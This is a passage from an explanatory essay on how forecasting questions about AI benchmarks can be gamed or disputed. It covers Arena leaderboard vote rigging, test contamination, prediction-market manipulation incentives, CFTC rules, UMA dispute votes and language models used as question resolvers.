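| 50 | 2.25 | 25 |

With 27 identical variants, the best score would be about two standard deviations too high. This isn't an estimate for Llama 4, because Meta's variants weren't identical and outsiders don't know how many votes each one got.

When variants differ in quality, part of the gain is real. Suppose their true scores have a standard deviation of 15 points and luck adds random error with a standard deviation of 11. The observed scores then have a standard deviation of √(15² + 11²) = 18.6, and the best of 27 will be about 37 points above the average variant. About 24 of those points reflect a better model and 13 reflect luck. Arena argued similarly in its reply that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. But the variant Arena's voters like best may not be best for other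 purposes.

The size of the effect is disputed. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports simulated gains of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. Arena replied that these figures depend on the researchers' assumptions about how much the variants would differ and are unrelated to its own data. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it would shrink towards zero as new votes came in.

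Arena is right that new votes help. If a lucky model starts with 1,000 votes and an excess of 22 points, adding 2,000 fresh votes reduces the excess to about 7. Counting only the fresh votes removes it. Arena also seems right that the two identical copies got unremarkable results, since their confidence intervals imply a gap of 17 points or more about one time in four. But a developer can exploit this kind of luck by publishing the higher score. An excess of 7 or 11 points is weak evidence of a model's quality, yet it can decide which company is in first place on the day a question resolves.

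### Arena's reply and its current rules

Arena denied favouring large companies. It said that any developer could test as many private variants as capacity allowed, and that it had published this policy in March 2024. It also said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in early 2025. By its count, open models had received 40.9% of battles. It promised to label scores based mostly on private tests and to list the models it retired.

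Meta entered a version of Llama 4 on Arena's public leaderboard that it had customised to appeal to human voters. That version entered in second place, while the one people could download ranked about thirtieth. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" and that Arena was updating its policies as a result.

Under its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena lists only models that the public can use or soon will. If a model appears on the leaderboard before its release, the developer must confirm in writing that the released version will be identical, and Arena removes the model if it isn't. The policy adopts some of the changes that Singh and colleagues recommended, but not the ones on selective publication.

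| Recommended change | Arena's current policy |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every variant tested | Arena gives private results only to the developer |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | No fixed limit |
| Retire the same share of open and proprietary models | No such rule |
| Show models in whatever pairings reduce uncertainty fastest | Public models usually have equal chances of appearing, with some adjustments |
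| List all retired models | Adopted |

Arena marks a score as "preliminary" if the model went through private testing and hasn't yet received enough votes since its release. Good Judgment Open's question excluded scores with this label. A developer can still test many variants and release the best one, but the score that eventually counts will depend much less on luck.

The operator can move the rankings too, even with good intentions. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena strengthened its filter for very common prompts in July 2025, and the filter removes about 10% of votes. In May 2026 Arena added votes from a new source and warned that scores might shift slightly. In July 2026 it recalculated the scores of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards, using only votes from July 1 onwards. A trader with a position on one of those leaderboards could have gained or lost money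 that day even though no model had changed.

### Leaked tests and developers who fund them

Benchmarks with fixed problems don't depend on voters, but test problems or their answers can get into a model's training data, which is called contamination. A model that can solve 60% of problems by itself and has memorised the answers to 20% of the test will score 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.60 = 68%. Contamination is often accidental, because developers train on much of the public internet, where people discuss benchmark problems.

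A developer that has seen a test can also gain an advantage without training on it, by using the problems to choose between versions of a model. This inflates the score in the same way as private testing on Arena. If a model solves 60% of such problems on average, its score on a 50-problem test will have a standard deviation of about 7 points. The highest-scoring of five equally good versions will score about 8 points too high on average.

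FrontierMath shows how hard such effects are to rule out. OpenAI's role in funding the benchmark became widely known only in December 2024, when it announced that its o3 model had scored more than 25%. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about the funding. Epoch AI said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. In April 2025, Epoch AI ran its own test of the released version of o3 and got about 10%.

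The gap doesn't show that OpenAI cheated, because the released model was not the one announced in December, OpenAI had probably used more computing power, and Epoch AI tested a newer set of problems. But at a 20% threshold, a question that accepted OpenAI's figure would have resolved Yes, while one that required an independent run of a released model would not have.

A model that had memorised the problems whose solutions OpenAI can see should do worse on the 50 whose solutions it can't, but 50 problems are too few to make this a strong check. If a model's true accuracy is about 60% on both the 250 accessible problems and the 50 held-out ones, its scores on the two sets will often differ by several points by chance. Only a gap of about 15 points or more would be statistically significant at the 5% level.

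In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting scores on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified because of similar problems, and recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI had been the benchmark's main sponsor and had helped create it in 2024 by having programmers select 500 tasks that seemed fair. In each task, a model tries to fix a real bug in a public software project, and the project's tests are run to see whether the fix works.

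OpenAI gave two reasons. It had audited 138 tasks that its models often failed and found that at least 59% had flawed tests that could reject correct solutions. It also found that leading models from several companies could reproduce some of the original fixes from memory. The flawed tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved every task correctly without having seen the answers might score only about 84%. A higher score could be a sign of memorisation.

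The answer to a forecasting question about the best SWE-bench Verified score at the end of 2026 would now depend partly on which companies still report scores. OpenAI helped design the test, competed on it and then encouraged others to abandon it. Its criticisms were specific and other people could check them, but the episode shows how much influence a competitor can have.

### How many votes it takes

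Anyone can vote on Arena, so a dishonest voter doesn't need to work for a developer. Arena keeps the models anonymous to prevent favouritism, but researchers have found that voters can often work out which model wrote an answer. Three groups have estimated how many dishonest votes it would take to change the rankings, all using copies of past votes rather than the live site.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) simulated attacks on a record of about 1.7 million votes. Raising the second-placed model to first took 696 dishonest votes, and raising the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127. The simulated attacker voted only when the favoured model appeared, which was rare, so the 696 votes required about 45,000 visits to the voting page. Models near the bottom were easier to move because they had fewer votes.

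An attacker can raise a model's rank in fewer visits by also voting in battles between other models, because the models' scores are linked. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) found that hundreds of dishonest votes could be enough to improve a model's rank this way. In one simulation with about 27,000 new votes, a model rose 15 places.

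*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) used a smaller set of about 100,000 votes on 55 models. Gaining two or three places took less than 2% of the total votes. With 10%, some models rose by as much as 20 places. The number of votes required grew roughly in proportion to the size of the leaderboard. Arena's main text leaderboard has more than five million votes, so 2% would be about 100,000. Its coding and search leaderboards are closer in size to the one in the study.

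Fleisig and colleagues found that flooding a leaderboard with prompts that suited a model could raise it by up to 15 places, even if every vote was honest. Adding copies of other models could have an equally large effect. They also looked for accidental shifts and found that including or excluding one company's models could move another company's model by one to four places relative to the rest.

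### Which defences worked

No defence in these studies stopped manipulation completely, but some made it much more expensive. Huang and colleagues worked with Arena's developers and estimated that attacking an unprotected leaderboard would cost about $440. Requiring voters to log in raises the cost because the attacker needs many accounts, and a daily limit on each account also raises it. Arena already had bot detection and limits on voting at the time, and was adding logins. It told the researchers it knew of no attempt to manipulate its rankings.

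Looking for unusual voting patterns worked well against careless attackers. It failed when the attacker consulted the public rankings and voted as an ordinary user would in battles that didn't matter to the attack. Publishing slightly wrong scores could expose that attacker, since someone whose votes followed the errors would stand out. Larger errors made detection easier but the rankings less accurate. Deliberate errors are hardly an option for a leaderboard that settles bets, because they could change who gets paid.

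Another defence is to ignore or discount prompts that people have used before. Huang and colleagues estimated that this would cost an attacker about $2.20 per visit, or $99,000 for the 45,000 visits in the example above. The defence would be a weaker obstacle to the method Min and colleagues studied, which needs far fewer visits.

Fleisig and colleagues tested a change to the scoring formula that gives less weight to wins by low-ranked models. With this change, the largest gain from adding copies fell from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose from 2.7 places to 2.8. For skewed prompts, they suggest sorting prompts into groups and giving each group equal weight, so that many prompts in one language would count no more than a few. Arena has adopted a simpler measure, limiting how often very common prompts count. In September 2025, it also began removing votes from people with statistically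 abnormal voting patterns.

### When manipulation pays

A trader can profit from moving an indicator if the bet is large enough to cover the cost. Suppose the trader buys *n* contracts at a price of *c* dollars each, and manipulation would give them a probability *s* of paying one dollar. Manipulation pays on average if

*n*(*s* − *c*) > cost of moving the source

If a trader buys 50,000 contracts at 12 cents, each paying $1 if it wins, and has a 50% chance of success, the expected payout is $25,000 and the contracts cost $6,000. The trader could therefore spend up to $19,000 on moving the source before expecting a loss. This limit is sensitive to the size of the bet, the price and the chance of success.

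| Contracts | Average price | Chance of success | Most the trader can spend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 12 cents | 50% | $19,000 |
| 50,000 | 30 cents | 50% | $10,000 |
| 5,000 | 12 cents | 50% | $1,900 |
| 50,000 | 12 cents | 10% | Nothing |

The second row shows what might happen in a market with few sellers, where the trader's own purchases drive up the price. These limits also assume a trader who cares only about the average result. In the first row, the trader loses everything half the time, including the money spent on manipulation.

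By the estimates for Arena, $19,000 is more than enough to attack an unprotected leaderboard but far too little for an attack that costs $99,000. The sums at stake can be much larger. Polymarket uses Arena's rankings to settle contracts on which company will have the best AI model, and one such contract had drawn $1.88 million in trading, according to Polymarket Explorer. An anonymous forum user has claimed to have made more than $10,000 by betting on Arena's rankings and rigging votes. Arena responded that its filters would have removed such votes, and the user's claim remains unconfirmed.

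Some indicators take little effort to move. In October 2025, traders on Kalshi and Polymarket were betting on which words would be said during an earnings call held by Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company. At the end of the call, its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said he had been following the market, then read out "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3". There is no sign that he had bet on it, but anyone in his position could have made money from even a small bet. Questions about what an AI company's chief executive will say, or when the company will release a model, have the same weakness.

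### Forecasters who can change the outcome

*Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets* (2007), by Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen, drops the usual assumption in forecasting theory that forecasters only observe the world. It models a company whose employees trade on an outcome they can also influence at some cost, such as whether a project will finish on time. The model predicts how much employees will manipulate the outcome and how this affects prices.

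Secrecy can determine whether manipulation is profitable. Suppose an event has a 12% chance of happening, and a trader holds 50,000 contracts that each pay $1 if it does. The trader can raise the chance to 62% by spending $12,500. This adds $25,000 to the contracts' expected value, so a trader who bought at 12 cents gains $12,500 on average after paying for the manipulation. If other traders foresee the manipulation, they will charge 62 cents from the start. The contracts are then worth what they cost, and the manipulator loses the $12,500.

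Even if traders foresee manipulation, someone who already owns the contracts still has an incentive to manipulate the result. Spending $12,500 adds $25,000 to their expected payout, whatever they paid for the contracts. Traders who know this will raise the price, and a reader may then mistake a forecast of manipulation for a forecast of AI progress.

Forecasting tournaments can create the same incentive without any trading. Under the Brier score, an honest forecaster who thinks an event has a 60% chance expects a penalty of 0.24. A forecaster who can prevent the event and then forecast 0% gets no penalty. *Prediction Mechanisms That Do Not Incentivize Undesirable Actions* (Shi, Conitzer and Guo, 2009) looks for scoring rules that never reward a forecaster for making the outcome worse for the organiser.

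For a yes/no question where Yes is the good outcome, one such rule gives a forecast *q* these scores, with higher being better:

Score = 2*q* − *q*² if Yes, −*q*² if No

If the true probability of the good outcome is *p* and the forecaster reports *q*, the expected score is *p*² − (*q* − *p*)². This is still highest when *q* = *p*, so the rule is proper. An honest forecaster expects a score of *p*², which rises with the chance of the good outcome. At 60%, the expected score is 0.36, and sabotaging the outcome would reduce it to zero.

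The drawback is that the rule rewards anyone who makes a Yes more likely, whether they help the project succeed or only inflate the score that the question uses as evidence of success. This reward is harmless only if the indicator matches the underlying event. Such rules are also expensive. Shi and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, the organiser must pay a multiple of what a mechanism that ignores sabotage would pay, and that this multiple grows in proportion to the number of forecasters.

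### Manipulation and inside knowledge

An employee who knows that their company will release a strong model next week can profit by betting on the leaderboard without influencing it. These trades move the price towards the true probability, which helps people who read the price as a forecast, but the traders on the other side lose money and may stop trading. The employee may also be breaking the law or the terms of their employment.

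Manipulation can also bring the price closer to the eventual resolution while making that resolution wrong. If a trader buys Yes at 12 cents and then rigs the leaderboard, the rising price correctly predicts a Yes resolution but isn't evidence of which model is better. A market's record of predicting resolutions accurately therefore can't show that it is free from manipulation.

Inside knowledge and the ability to change the outcome can overlap. A manager who knows the release date may also be able to postpone the release until after the deadline. Forbidding employees to trade on questions about their own company addresses both problems, provided that the exchange can identify those employees.

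### What US law requires

Under the US Commodity Exchange Act, an exchange approved by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), such as Kalshi, may list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". The rule covers the contract's design, including its resolution source, so the exchange is supposed to consider the risk of manipulation before anyone trades. Separate rules forbid manipulation itself.

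In March 2026 the CFTC issued an advisory that applied this duty to prediction markets. The Block's *CFTC unveils sweeping rule proposal for fast-growing prediction markets* reports that the CFTC described exchanges in the advisory as the front-line regulators. According to the law firm Katten, the agency also reminded them to monitor trading in real time and to avoid contracts that are easy to manipulate. Neither duty comes with a numerical test, but an exchange could create its own by comparing the largest position it allows with the estimated cost of moving the source.

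The CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), a rule proposed on June 12, deals instead with which subjects are acceptable. The existing rule bans contracts that involve terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or illegal activity. The proposal would replace the ban with a review of individual contracts. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFTC Proposes New Rules for Event Contracts on Prediction Markets*, the CFTC would first determine whether a contract falls under the relevant part of the law, then whether it involves one of the listed activities, and only then consider the public interest.

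Most contracts on AI benchmarks involve none of the five activities, so the CFTC's proposal would probably affect them little. In sport, according to Cahill's *CFTC Event Contract Proposal Outlines the Way Ahead for Prediction Markets* (2026), the proposal favours contracts on combined results, such as a final score, over those that depend on one person's actions. By the same logic, a contract on the average of several independent benchmarks is safer than one on a single company's announcement.

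Public comments closed on July 27, 2026. If the CFTC adopts a final version of the proposal, it will take effect 60 days later and will also apply to contracts that exchanges have already listed (Cahill, 2026). The duty to avoid easily manipulated contracts already applies, whether or not the CFTC adopts it.

### Remedies

The best protection against contamination is a test whose problems the developers haven't seen. The test should have enough problems to give a precise score, and its owner should replace problems after use. When the owner tests a model through a company's servers, the company receives every problem, even if it never gets the answers. The problems are therefore fully secret only the first time they are used, unless the company agrees not to keep them and someone can verify that.

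Criteria can also require an independent organisation to run the test. This stops a company from reporting the best of many attempts or choosing an unusually favourable setup. Independent testing takes longer and costs more, and the organisation may never test the model in question, so the criteria need a grace period and a default answer.

Requiring a released model prevents a repeat of the Llama 4 case. For a leaderboard like Arena, the question should also exclude preliminary scores, so that a developer gains little from lucky results in private tests. Neither condition stops a company from releasing a model trained to please Arena's voters. A question meant to measure general ability therefore needs a second source that rewards different things.

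Manipulation is easy to plan when a question resolves on the leaderboard's standings at one announced moment. Suppose instead that the platform reads the leaderboard on a day chosen at random from a 30-day window, after trading has closed. A manipulator who can hold first place for only three of those days has a 10% chance of success. As the last row of the table shows, a bet at 12 cents then loses money on average, even before the cost of manipulation. Averaging the scores over the window has a similar effect and doesn't require a trustworthy random draw.

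Windows are less effective against rigged votes on Arena, because a vote counts until somebody removes it, but they do give Arena time to find and delete such votes. Requiring a minimum lead also helps. If a company has to be 20 points ahead to count as first, and the question otherwise resolves as a tie, a few hundred rigged votes are much less likely to decide it. However, more questions will end in a tie, which traders tend to dislike.

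Position limits reduce the reward for manipulation. If moving the source costs at least $5,000, contracts that pay $1 trade at 12 cents, and manipulation works half the time, the exchange can make it unprofitable by limiting each trader to 5,000/(0.50 − 0.12), or about 13,000 contracts. The limit works only if the exchange checks identities, since a manipulator could otherwise spread the bet over several accounts. It also restricts well-informed honest traders, so prices may become less accurate. An exchange can set a higher limit for contracts whose sources are expensive to move and a lower one for contracts that depend on a single person's words.

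## Who decides a disputed question

Even when a question has a sound source, its outcome depends on the resolver. Resolvers come in four main kinds.

| Resolver | What it works from | Who can overrule it | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform staff (Metaculus, Kalshi) | The criteria and the named source | The platform itself | Users depend on one organisation with limited staff time |
| Expert council | The criteria and the members' own judgement | Usually nobody | Forecasters end up predicting the members' opinions |
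| Token-holder vote (UMA, for Polymarket) | Public evidence and argument | Nobody, once the vote is final | A large holder can vote for their own bet |
| Language models | The criteria and search results | Whoever runs them | Several models make the same mistake, and some hardly ever annul |

### Staff and councils

Metaculus's administrators can correct an incorrect resolution. But Metaculus requires stronger evidence if nobody raised the problem while the question was open, so forecasters should report a flaw when they first see it.

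Metaculus' *Question Writing* explains that the platform rejects questions that would take an administrator more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless they are especially important. An administrator can look up a leaderboard in that time, but not order three coffees through a chatbot or run a model on an old Atari game, so the writer of a question that needs such a test should arrange for someone else to carry it out.

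Kalshi's staff refer ambiguous cases to an Outcome Review Committee, according to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026). This process is quick and makes it clear who is responsible, but traders have to trust a single company.

Some questions have no source that staff can look up. For questions that might rank in the top 1% by impact, Metaculus can appoint a Resolution Council, one or more people named in the criteria who decide the outcome. If a member is unavailable, Metaculus may choose a replacement.

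Parallel Forecast, the group behind the AI Forecasting Dictionary, had earlier set up an AI Forecasting Resolution Council of volunteer researchers, open to any forecasting project. A council could decide whether a competent team would have succeeded at something nobody had tried, such as building a program that learns superhuman Othello purely by playing against itself. It could also judge whether a result on a new benchmark matched an old threshold.

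The disadvantage is that a forecaster who knows the panel members' views can outscore one who knows more about AI. Many AI researchers also have ties to the companies involved. The criteria should therefore bar anyone with a stake in the outcome and explain how to replace a member. Parallel Forecast also suggested picking judges at random for each case, which makes them harder to lobby and their views harder to guess.

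### From proposal to vote

Polymarket leaves most outcomes to the public, through UMA's system of bonded proposals, challenges and votes. When Polymarket creates a question, its software stores the rules and sends UMA a request for an answer. A proposer then posts a bond and answers Yes, No or an even split, and a challenger has to match that bond. In current versions, the first challenge cancels the proposal and opens a new request. If a second challenge leads to a vote, people who have staked UMA tokens submit sealed votes and reveal them later. Each vote is weighted by the number of tokens the voter has staked.

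With the reset, one careless proposal or objection doesn't have to delay the outcome by several days. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, used blockchain records to reconstruct the history of 185,550 Polymarket questions up to the end of November 2025. After a reset, a new proposal typically arrived within 5 to 48 minutes, depending on the software version.

Those questions drew 159,447 proposals and 1,604 disputes, or about one dispute per hundred proposals. In 253 cases, the dispute was against a proposal made after a reset. Settlement then typically took about three to four days. Disputes can still involve a lot of money. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) puts total trading in disputed Polymarket events at $972 million by October 2025.

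Most challenges concern proposals made too early rather than fraud or difficult wording. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) classified 3,323 UMA voting records from before June 2026. In 54% of them, voters decided that the proposal had come too early. They chose Yes in 25%, No in 19% and "unknown" in 2%.

Question writers can prevent some premature proposals by stating the earliest date a question can resolve to each answer. Suppose a question allows a benchmark's owner three months after the deadline to publish results. Someone may propose No the day after the deadline because no score has appeared. Proposers would know to wait if the question said, "This question can resolve Yes as soon as a qualifying score appears, but cannot resolve No before April 1, 2028."

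The public's part in this process is smaller than it may seem. UMA's newer software lets a request restrict proposals to approved addresses, although Polymarket's help pages say anyone can propose. In November 2025, one address made 45% of the 27,378 proposals on the newest version, and five addresses made 71%. Disputes were spread more widely, with 39 addresses raising 64 of them. These counts may not match the number of people involved, because a person can control several addresses or share one with others.

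More than 99.7% of first proposals on that version matched the final outcome between September and November. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because an unchallenged proposal automatically becomes the outcome. The process depends on somebody checking each proposal within two hours, which is more likely for a popular election market than for an obscure AI benchmark.

Nechepurenko found that Polymarket's software gives administrators emergency powers to pause a question and, under some conditions, resolve it by hand. They seldom use these powers. The records contain 17 events in which administrators paused or flagged a question, and ten other administrative events.

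### The Ukraine minerals market

In March 2025, Polymarket had a contract, with about $7 million in trading, on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April. Someone proposed resolving it as Yes when no qualifying agreement existed. Another user used the dispute process to challenge the proposal, but the market still settled as Yes. Polymarket called this an unprecedented attack by a "whale", someone who holds a very large number of tokens.

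The evidence was public, so better research would not have helped. The winning vote defines the outcome, and token holders may also own shares in the market they are voting on. Once the true answer is clear, shares in the wrong answer cost almost nothing. Suppose someone buys a million of them at 2 cents each. If the vote goes the wrong way, the shares pay $1 million, for a profit of $980,000.

To deter corrupt votes, UMA relies on the price of its token falling after one. The size of that loss isn't tied to what an attacker could gain from a particular market. Suppose an attacker owns $10 million in tokens and makes about $1 million on a market's shares by corrupting the vote. If the scandal lowers the token's price by 5%, they lose $500,000, about half of what they made. The fall in price doesn't compensate the traders on the other side.

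### Making a false outcome unprofitable

Liu, Yang and colleagues propose putting enough of the voters' own money at risk in each market. Let *G* be the most that anyone could gain from a false outcome, and let *α* be the share of the vote needed to decide it. The voters must then stake at least

required stake = *G*/*α*

With *α* = 0.65 for UMA, voters need to stake about $3.08 million in total if an attacker could gain $2 million. To control 65% of the vote, the attacker has to put up at least $2 million of that, and loses it if reviewers later find the outcome false.

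The same tokens can back several markets, which could make an attack profitable. If $2 million in tokens controlled the vote in two markets, an attacker could gain $4 million and lose only $2 million. The protocol therefore adds up each voter's obligations across all the markets they back and postpones some markets if the total exceeds the voter's stake.

UMA's voters answer to no higher authority, so the proposal adds a second tier of review. After the vote, the market pays out as usual, but the winning voters' tokens stay locked for a time, such as 48 hours. Anyone can post a bond and appeal. If the reviewers find the vote was wrong, they take the locked tokens and use them to compensate users. They don't reverse the payout, so honest traders don't have to wait for the review to end. However, the market's official outcome would stay wrong, so a forecasting platform that adopted the scheme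 should also correct the outcome to keep its forecasters' scores accurate.

Honest voters also need a reason to check the evidence. The researchers used a simulation based on past disputes to calculate how much each market would have to pay these voters.

| Average cost of checking one market, per voter | Reward that would be enough in 99% of markets |
|---|---|
| $0.20 (mostly AI) | About $20 |
| $1 (5 minutes of work) | About $120 |
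| $4 (20 minutes of work) | About $480 |

The $750 bond that the losing side forfeits would cover any of these.

The simulation excluded 24 of 3,029 challenged markets because an attacker could have gained so much that all the voters' tokens together could not have met the requirement. These markets have the most at stake. An exchange could send them straight to trusted reviewers, as Liu, Yang and colleagues suggest, or limit how much money a market can hold.

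The security proof assumes that someone appeals every false outcome and that the reviewers are always right, so the proposal still depends on a trusted authority, although much less often. The proof also assumes that each question has one correct answer, which excludes disputes about what a question means. In those disputes, taking money from voters on the losing side would punish them for a reasonable reading.

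### Language models as resolvers

Language models are cheap enough to check every question, and several studies have tested how well they do. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes how FutureSearch used them to write and resolve questions. The models drafted 14,073 questions, mostly from news articles and company forecasts. Other models then filtered out trivial, ambiguous and duplicate questions, leaving 1,499.

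In January 2026, three AI agents running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro searched the web and resolved each question. They disagreed on 131, so a fourth agent, running on Anthropic's Opus 4.5, assessed those. In total, 436 questions resolved Yes, 1,058 resolved No, and the system annulled five.

All five annulments came from Opus. Gemini alone would have annulled nothing, because it tended to accept search snippets without checking whether the criteria allowed the source. An expert resolved a random sample of 100 of the questions by hand and concluded that three needed annulment. The required data weren't available for any of the three, in one case because a US government shutdown had stopped their collection. The system annulled only one of them. It also gave the wrong answer to two questions that didn't need annulment, for a total of four errors.

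From these counts, Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 3.9% of the questions should have been annulled (with a uniform prior, three cases in 100 give 4/102) and that the resolver was right about 95% of the time. At that rate, about 58 of the 1,499 questions should have been annulled, so the system probably gave a definite answer to dozens of questions that had no definite answer.

Metaculus has annulled about 8% of its questions, and the study presents its own lower figure as a success for automated question writing. That may be right, but the study's 95% interval runs from 1.1% to 8.4%, which includes Metaculus's rate. The generated questions also ran for three months at most, while many Metaculus questions run for years, which gives their sources more time to fail. When FutureSearch asked outside forecasters to rate 149 of its questions, they considered 12 (8%) too flawed to resolve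 properly.

Using several different models helps less than one might expect. Kota gave three models, from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta, the same search results for 1,189 Kalshi questions and compared their answers with Kalshi's own outcomes. The best single model was right 82.4% of the time. A vote weighted by the models' confidence was right 83.4% of the time. If the models had made their mistakes independently, a simple majority would have been right about 91% of the time, but they often failed on the same questions. (The same caution applies to a council whose members all read the same news.)

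In one case, the question was whether the S&P 500 share index would pass a certain level in 2025. It did, but the search returned only old forecasts, so all three models answered No for lack of proof. In another, the models had information that a US budget bill would cut more from Medicaid than the question required, but they answered No because no source confirmed that the bill had become law. The models could answer only Yes or No, so they could not request more evidence. UMA's own experimental bot can answer "too early", which is a better design.

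Letting the models debate seemed to make things worse, as accuracy fell to 76.1%. Kota attributes this to confident but mistaken models persuading the others, but the study's counts don't support this very well. During the debate, the models changed 45 correct answers to wrong ones and 43 wrong answers to correct ones, a net loss of two, yet they finished with about 80 fewer correct answers than simple voting produced. Even before the debate, unanimous answers in that group were right 80% of the time, compared with 88% in the group that voted independently. The two groups used different prompts, which may explain more of the gap than persuasion does.

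Agreement between models is still useful for deciding which questions need a person. The models were right 97.9% of the time when they agreed and were confident, which happened on 47% of the questions, but the majority was right only 58% of the time when they disagreed. A platform could resolve the questions with confident agreement automatically and send the rest to staff. It should expect slightly worse results on new questions, because Kota chose the confidence cut-off using the same data.

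Accuracy also depended on the subject. The weighted vote was right on 93% of sports questions but only 58% of those about companies, the category most relevant to AI forecasts. The 58% figure comes from 50 questions, and newer models would probably do better. Still, criteria that give the exact page to read would spare a resolver much of the searching that caused these errors.

Wen and colleagues studied harder cases, 259 Polymarket questions that users had disputed and UMA then settled. They asked five models to search for information from before the decision and resolve each question. The best, DeepSeek V3.1, agreed with UMA on 89.6% of the questions, and the worst on 71.4%. Because these figures measure agreement rather than accuracy, if the token holders got a question wrong, as they did with the Ukraine market, a model that made the same mistake would count as correct. The models may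 also have read public arguments about the dispute or seen the market's price.

Four models were much worse at predicting from the rules alone which questions would end in a dispute. The best was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Wen and colleagues infer that clear wording is not decisive in preventing disputes. But the models may be bad at spotting unclear wording, and many disputes are about premature proposals, which have little to do with how clearly the question defines the event. A question writer will probably learn more by giving a model several borderline cases and asking how it would resolve each one.

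### Text or intent

Better evidence doesn't help when people agree on what happened but disagree about what a word means. A Polymarket question with over $200 million in trading asked whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit in public before July 2025. He attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Some traders called that a suit, while others objected that the pieces didn't match or that he had no tie. UMA's voters settled on No, and many traders accused them of bias.

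At the Super Bowl halftime show in February 2026, the rapper Cardi B danced on stage but didn't clearly sing. Polymarket's question on whether she would perform resolved Yes. Kalshi judged its contract ambiguous and paid out at the last traded price, which was 26 cents for Yes and 74 cents for No. Someone who had bought Yes on Kalshi at 10 cents made a profit, while someone who had bought it at 40 cents lost money. Either platform could have avoided the problem by defining "perform" as singing or rapping at least one line into a microphone. A question about the release of an AI model should likewise define "release", since a company may first offer the model to a few hundred customers.

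When the criteria are clear but exclude an outcome the question was meant to cover, the resolver must choose between the wording and the intent. A Kalshi contract on student debt defined broad forgiveness in detail but required a law or an executive order. In 2022 the US government announced debt relief by other means, so traders who had correctly predicted the policy lost their money.

David Manheim's post *Systematizing Epistemics* describes this as a choice between rules and principles. Question writers can set rules that settle the details in advance, or state their aims and a procedure for deciding the details later. Manheim notes that American accounting standards mostly rely on rules, while international ones lean towards principles. He thinks forecasters have drifted into relying on rules and should choose the balance deliberately.

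One of his examples is a question on whether Democrats would pass a gun bill, H.R. 2280, with 51 votes in the Senate. The question is precise, but it would resolve No if Congress put the same measures into another bill. Asking about "a bill such as H.R. 2280" would come closer to what people want to know, but would leave more to the resolver's judgment.

One reply to *Systematizing Epistemics* accepts that the letter and the spirit of a question often conflict, but argues that the uncertainty a principle creates would do more harm than the occasional wrong answer. The discussion also produced a compromise in which the intent decides only when the wording is ambiguous. But people disagree about which wording is clear, and a question can seem unambiguous to its author and still confuse a careful forecaster.

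Metaculus compares resolution criteria to a contract and follows a reasonable reading of the text wherever it can. It also applies common sense, so it takes a question about whether a nuclear detonation will occur in a Japanese city by 2030 to mean a new detonation, not those of 1945. Common sense could not settle another question, which asked whether Facebook would introduce a feature to explain its news feed recommendations. Facebook already had one, which the author hadn't known, and Metaculus resolved the question as Ambiguous.

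Following the question's text is the better default when strangers have money at stake, because they can all read it and few of them know the author. Intent deserves more weight on questions that run for many years, because nobody can foresee every way AI might develop and a council can apply intent consistently. Even then, intent only helps if the question's purpose is evident. The student debt contract had an evident purpose, but the purpose of the Zelenskyy question doesn't show whether a suit's trousers have to match its jacket.

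### Clarifying an open question

A resolver who notices an ambiguity early can clarify the question instead of waiting for a dispute. This helps people who haven't forecast yet but can be unfair to those who have. Metaculus considers a clarification most appropriate when the question opened recently, when its criteria contradict each other, or when the change adds missing detail without altering the meaning much.

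The timing of a clarification affects forecasters' scores because Metaculus averages them over the life of a question. Suppose a 100-day question asks whether a company will "release" a model. A forecaster who assumes that a limited preview counts gives it 80%. An administrator then announces that it doesn't, the forecaster switches to 20%, and the question resolves No. The forecaster's Baseline score is about +58 if the clarification comes after 5 days and about −112 if it comes after 90, even though the forecaster judged the company's plans equally well in both cases.

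On a prediction market, a clarification can immediately change what traders' shares are worth. If it lowers the price from 80 cents to 20, someone with 10,000 Yes shares loses $6,000. Anyone who knows about it beforehand can profit, so whoever writes clarifications should not be allowed to trade on the question.

Polymarket's question creators issued 1,549 clarifications in the period that Nechepurenko studied, affecting 1,350 questions, or fewer than 1%. He matched them to requests for an answer, which gave 1,711 pairs because a question gets a new request after each reset. In 83% of the pairs, the clarification came after the request but before anyone had proposed an outcome. Polymarket normally sends the request when it creates the question, so people may already have been trading for weeks by the time of the clarification. In another 13%, the clarification came after a proposal, including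 51 pairs in which UMA had already settled the request. These figures don't show whether the clarifications changed prices or outcomes.

Polymarket tells creators in its documentation not to change a question's fundamental intent, but an author can set a firmer limit in the criteria, for example: "Until March 1, 2027, the author may add rules for cases that these criteria do not cover. The author may not change an answer that the criteria already give. Each addition will appear here with its date and time." If a flaw turns up after that date, or can't be fixed without changing the question's meaning, the author should write a new question.

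## Rewriting one question from start to finish

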